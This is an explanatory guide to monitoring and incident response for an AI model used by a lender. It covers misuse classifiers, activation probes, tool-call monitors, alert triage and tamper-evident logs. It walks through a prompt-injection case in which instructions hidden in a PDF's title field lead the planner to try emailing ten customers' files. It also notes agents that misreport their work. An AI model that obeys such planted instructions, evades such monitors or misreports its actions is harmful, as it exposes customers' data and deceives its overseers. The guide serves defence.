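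*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A check that takes very little computation screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so false alarms affected at most 0.05% of queries. The system used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation.

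The researchers don't give a simple detection rate for the complete system. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, an attack that drew detailed answers to most of their target questions. Testing of the previous system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the testers would have found about four in the new system, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck.

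Attackers who target the lender want money and customer data, so the lender would have to train or test a classifier on examples such as doctored payslips. It should also expect attackers to adapt to any filter.

### Detectors that read a model's activations

While a language model processes text, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token. A small classifier called a probe can learn which patterns in these numbers accompany harmful requests. Probes need little extra compute because they use activations the model has already calculated. Anthropic's system uses a probe as its first check.

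*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built to detect people using Reflection AI's Beam model for cyberattacks. It was trained on over a million labelled chunks of conversation, each containing one request, action or explanation. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test, whereas a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The probe also flagged 5.44% of the harmless test conversations, many of which involved legitimate security work, and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

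Running the probe on an extra processor reduced the model's output speed by 0.6% with 64 users at once. Without the extra processor, output speed fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

The researchers also replayed attacks that had already worked on Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, although 16 of the 88 harmful goals could still be reached in at least one way. The attackers had not known about the probe, so this doesn't show how it would perform against someone trying to evade it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their methods did little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks, but that sending a probe's uncertain cases (fewer than 10% of the total) to a language model gave fewer errors than using either alone.

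*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that a good test score also doesn't prove that a probe's alarms are useful in practice. A probe's alarm gives the analyst a score instead of a reason, though it can show the words at which the score crossed the limit.

The lender can't read the activations of a model that another company hosts. But it can ask which probes the supplier runs, what they detect and whether the lender will receive the alerts.

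### Monitoring tool calls

A monitor can also check what the assistant tries to do and ignore what it writes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The explanations could lead it to treat an action as already approved by the user, and the results could contain hidden instructions that mislead it as well as the agent.

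In Anthropic's tests, a quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second check reduced this to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, but the share of real dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 such actions to test, so the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

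People may do much worse. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier caught 89%. After 50 or more requests, people caught about 5%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own projects, so careful employees might do better. The lender should still plant some of its false income changes late in a shift, when employees are tired.

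### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 0.1% of the lender's 1,000,000 messages a year are hostile. A filter that catches 95% of them finds 950 and misses 50. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, it raises 9,990 false alarms, so 8.7% of its 10,940 alerts are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile messages the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless ones it flags, then

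Share of alerts that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| Situation | Real alerts | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original filter | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| It catches 99% of attacks | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| It wrongly flags only 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| Only 0.01% of messages are hostile | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Reducing false alarms helps analysts much more than catching a few more attacks. But the lender can't know *p* exactly, so it should keep reviewing a random sample of unflagged messages.

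The original filter raises about 30 alerts a day, two or three of them for real attacks. At three minutes each, reviewing the alerts takes 547 hours a year. Blocking every flagged message would turn away 9,990 legitimate ones a year, so the lender uses the filter only to raise alerts and relies on limits to the assistant's tools to block harmful actions.

### Letting a language model sort the alerts

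The lender could have a language model dismiss the obvious false alarms. In Canale's simulation, the model dismissed 90% of the false alarms but also 31% to 44% of the attacks it saw. At those rates, the lender would save about 450 hours a year, but the model would dismiss between 295 and 418 of the lender's 950 real alerts. Attackers could increase that number by putting an innocent explanation for their activity in text that the model reads.

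How well a language model investigates security alerts depends heavily on the system's design. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a model missed 40.4% of attacks, often because it had not retrieved all the evidence. Having a separate reviewer check its conclusions and requiring stronger evidence before closing an alert reduced the miss rate to 3.1%. The test used public datasets, whose attacks may be easier to investigate than unfamiliar ones.

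In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners with experience of language models. Most valued the models for reports and other repetitive tasks but rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents. Their main worry shifted from false alarms to attacks that staff would miss by relying too much on a model.

Canale found a safer arrangement, in which a fixed policy sends the riskiest alerts to people regardless of the model's assessment. The complete system detected 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it assessed. But in three new simulations, it dismissed four attacks. The lender lets a model gather documents and suggest an order for reviewing alerts, but only a person can close an alert that involves a tool call or another customer's file.

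### Reasons attached to alerts

Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* that knowing the reason for an alert can help an analyst confirm it and then repair the damage. Several of them work for the security company CrowdStrike, and their paper doesn't measure the benefit.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that picks out relevant information about each alert. People working alone were right 65.4% of the time and took 187 seconds per alert. With one round of help, they were right 86.5% of the time and took 142 seconds. At those speeds, the lender's 10,940 alerts would take 432 hours instead of 568. People who consulted the assistant repeatedly were right only 65.4% of the time, the same as people working alone.

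The kind of reason matters too. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated alerts.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| The system's confidence | 65% | 18.4 |
| A reason in plain language | 71% | 16.7 |
| A counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 |
| Confidence, with a reason on request | 82% | 19.1 |

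Plain-language reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Every alert came with an explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations helped. Each participant saw only four alerts with each kind of explanation. The lender would save about 14 hours a year by using the fastest kind instead of the slowest, so it should choose between them based on accuracy.

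An explanation can also make a false alarm more convincing. *PROVEX* (2025), a paper on explaining an intrusion detector's alerts, describes harmless maintenance that the detector flagged because it was rare. The explanation correctly showed which events had seemed unusual, which made the alert look justified. An inaccurate explanation can lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Suppose hidden text in a payslip triggers an alert, but the explanation attributes it to a login from abroad. The analyst calls the applicant, learns that she is on holiday and closes the case without opening the payslip.

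The lender's alerts therefore show the passage or tool call that triggered them and link to the original document. Analysts see the alerts in the tool they already use, because explanations help mainly when they fit into existing work, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

### The record of one decision

The provenance record covers components and documents. The lender's full record of a decision also shows what the assistant was allowed to do and what it did, as in this income change:

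| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | The applicant's message and the time it arrived |
| Model version | The supplier's name, the model's version and its settings |
| Instructions | System prompt, version 9 |
| Retrieved documents | The payslip of March 3 and "Proof of income", version 12, with their hashes |
| Tool calls | Read the payslip with tool version 3.2, then proposed an income of $31,000 |
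| Permissions | This applicant's file only, until the conversation ended |
| Approval | Employee 31 compared the figure with the payslip and confirmed it |
| Explanation given | The exact reply, and the line naming the documents the assistant opened |

The lender keeps every old version of the prompt and the policy, since a version number is useless without the text it refers to. It also records refused actions because these can be the first sign of an attack.

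### Hash-chained logs

An intruder may try to edit the log. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable by calculating each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version shows how the chain works. The software turns each entry into a number. It then multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits as the new hash. The first entry uses 100 as the previous hash.

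| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the payslip | 214 | 31 × 100 + 214 = 3,314 | 314 |
| Tried to email ten files | 587 | 31 × 314 + 587 = 10,321 | 321 |
| Blocked the email | 342 | 31 × 321 + 342 = 10,293 | 293 |

If an intruder changes the middle entry to "Sent a confirmation", with the number 590, its hash becomes 324 and the last entry's hash becomes 386. Neither matches its stored value. With the toy function, the intruder could easily find another entry that gives 321, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

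An intruder who controls the whole log can still recalculate every hash or delete the newest entries. The lender therefore sends the latest hash to a separate system every minute. If that system received 293, a rewritten chain ending in 386 can't pass as the original.

Hash chaining doesn't show that an entry was true when written. If the assistant could write to the log, an attacker could trick it into adding a false entry, and the chain would preserve it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete entries. At the lender, the software that carries out tool calls writes the log, and the assistant has no tool that can change it.

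### Why not just ask the assistant?

When asked why it sent an email, a language model writes a plausible answer from the text in its context, without looking up the cause. That text may still contain the attacker's instructions. Smyth and colleagues found that agents can misreport their work even without an attacker. An investigator can check the action record against the mail server and the database.

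Running the request again may not reproduce the attack either, because a model's output is partly random and the surrounding text or data may have changed. If a malicious document succeeds against the assistant once in 200 attempts, an investigator who tries it 20 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the attack succeed.

### Protecting the log

The lender stores a reference and a hash in the log instead of each document, to make the log less useful to a thief. Analysts need a case number and a colleague's approval to open a document. The software records who reads the log.

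Nobody should be able to alter the chain, so the lender keeps personal details in a separate store, under the deletion dates it has already set, and chains only their hashes. The chain remains valid when the lender deletes the details. Someone could guess a simple value such as an income by hashing every likely amount, so the software adds a long random number before hashing and deletes that number along with the details.

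### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as the lender's scoring model, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. These duties apply to this kind of system from December 2, 2027.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the national authority that supervises them. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure. If an attacker made the scoring model discriminate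 against women, the lender might have to report it, but a blocked email from the assistant probably wouldn't count.

The GDPR already applies and sets a shorter deadline. A company must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. It must document every breach, including those it doesn't report. If the lender is a bank, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act also requires a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major.

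### The response, in order

1. Stop the agent. Anyone on the security team can pause the assistant without asking a manager. It receives about 114 messages an hour, so an unnecessary one-hour pause delays 114 replies. Staff pause it instead of restarting it, because a restart could erase its working memory.
2. Revoke its credentials. Someone who has copied the assistant's access tokens can use them even while the assistant is paused.
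3. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the logs, the assistant's memory and the suspicious files to storage that the assistant can't reach, and suspend the deletion dates for those records.
4. Find out who was affected. Staff search for the same file, address or software version across all conversations, because the first alert may not have been the first attack.
5. Restore a known state. Engineers return to the last version that passed its tests. They reverse harmful changes to records one by one, since restoring an old copy of the whole database would also erase honest corrections.
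6. Notify the authorities and the people affected.
7. Correct wrong decisions. The lender scores an application again if the first score used false data.

The lender can't always finish one step before starting the next. The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline may pass while staff are still counting victims, but the regulation lets a company send an initial report and add details later. The lender practises the whole procedure twice a year and measures how long it takes to stop the assistant after an alert. *SoK*, the survey of critical infrastructure, lists the time from detection to containment among its criteria for judging such systems.

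### Reconstructing the attempted theft

Suppose the security team receives an alert that the assistant tried to email ten customers' files while summarising a PDF for loan officer 12. The log shows this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| April 13, 21:47 | Someone signed in to an applicant's account uploads the PDF |
| April 14, 08:30 | An engineer installs version 3.3 of the document-reading tool |
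| 10:12:04 | Officer 12 types, "Summarise this document" |
| 10:12:05 | The planner receives the officer's request and the PDF's title |
| 10:12:09 | The planner writes a plan to email ten files to an outside address |
| 10:12:11 | The software opens the files, because officer 12 may read them |
| 10:12:12 | The software blocks the email and alerts the security team |
| 10:19 | An analyst pauses the assistant |

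The planner should never have received anything from the PDF. The attacker had written the instruction in the PDF's title field, which readers often don't see, as well as in white text on the last page. Version 3.2 of the tool discarded titles, but version 3.3 passed them on. The lender had tested the new version with instructions hidden in the pages, but never in the title.

To confirm the cause, engineers run the PDF through an isolated copy of the system 50 times with each version. The planner tries to send files in 31 of the runs with version 3.3 and in none with version 3.2. The log of the model's inputs shows that the ten files never reached the model's host, and the mail server's separate records show no message to the outside address.

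The log shows which account uploaded the PDF, but not who wrote it. The applicant could be the attacker, the victim of a stolen password or someone who received a doctored payslip. The lender pauses the application and asks the applicant to prove their identity, without accusing them of anything.

Staff then check the 14 income changes that the assistant proposed between 08:30 and 10:19. One honest applicant's payslip had an outdated title, "Salary $27,000", but the page showed $33,000. The assistant proposed the figure from the title, an employee confirmed it by mistake, and the scoring model refused the loan. Nobody had attacked this applicant, and the filter had raised no alert. The engineers return to version 3.2 and add titles to their tests.

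### What the customers are told

The GDPR probably doesn't require the lender to write to the ten customers, since nobody outside the company saw their files. The lender writes anyway, because they may want to know and ten letters cost little. The letter doesn't mention the title field, because other attackers could try it elsewhere, but the auditor receives the full record.

> On April 14, someone tried to trick our computer assistant into sending ten customers' files, including yours, to an outside email address. The assistant opened your file, which contains your name, address, income and bank statements, but our software blocked the email. We checked our records and found no sign that your information left our systems. We have fixed the fault. You don't need to change your password or bank account. If anyone contacts you about this and asks for a password or payment, please don't reply.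 You can call us on the number in your loan agreement to ask questions or to reach our data protection officer.

The applicant with the wrong income receives a different letter:

> On April 14, we declined your loan because our records gave your income as $27,000. Your payslip shows $33,000. Our assistant proposed the wrong figure, and our employee did not notice. We are sorry. We have corrected our records and reassessed your application, and we can now offer you the loan you asked for. If the delay cost you money, please tell us.
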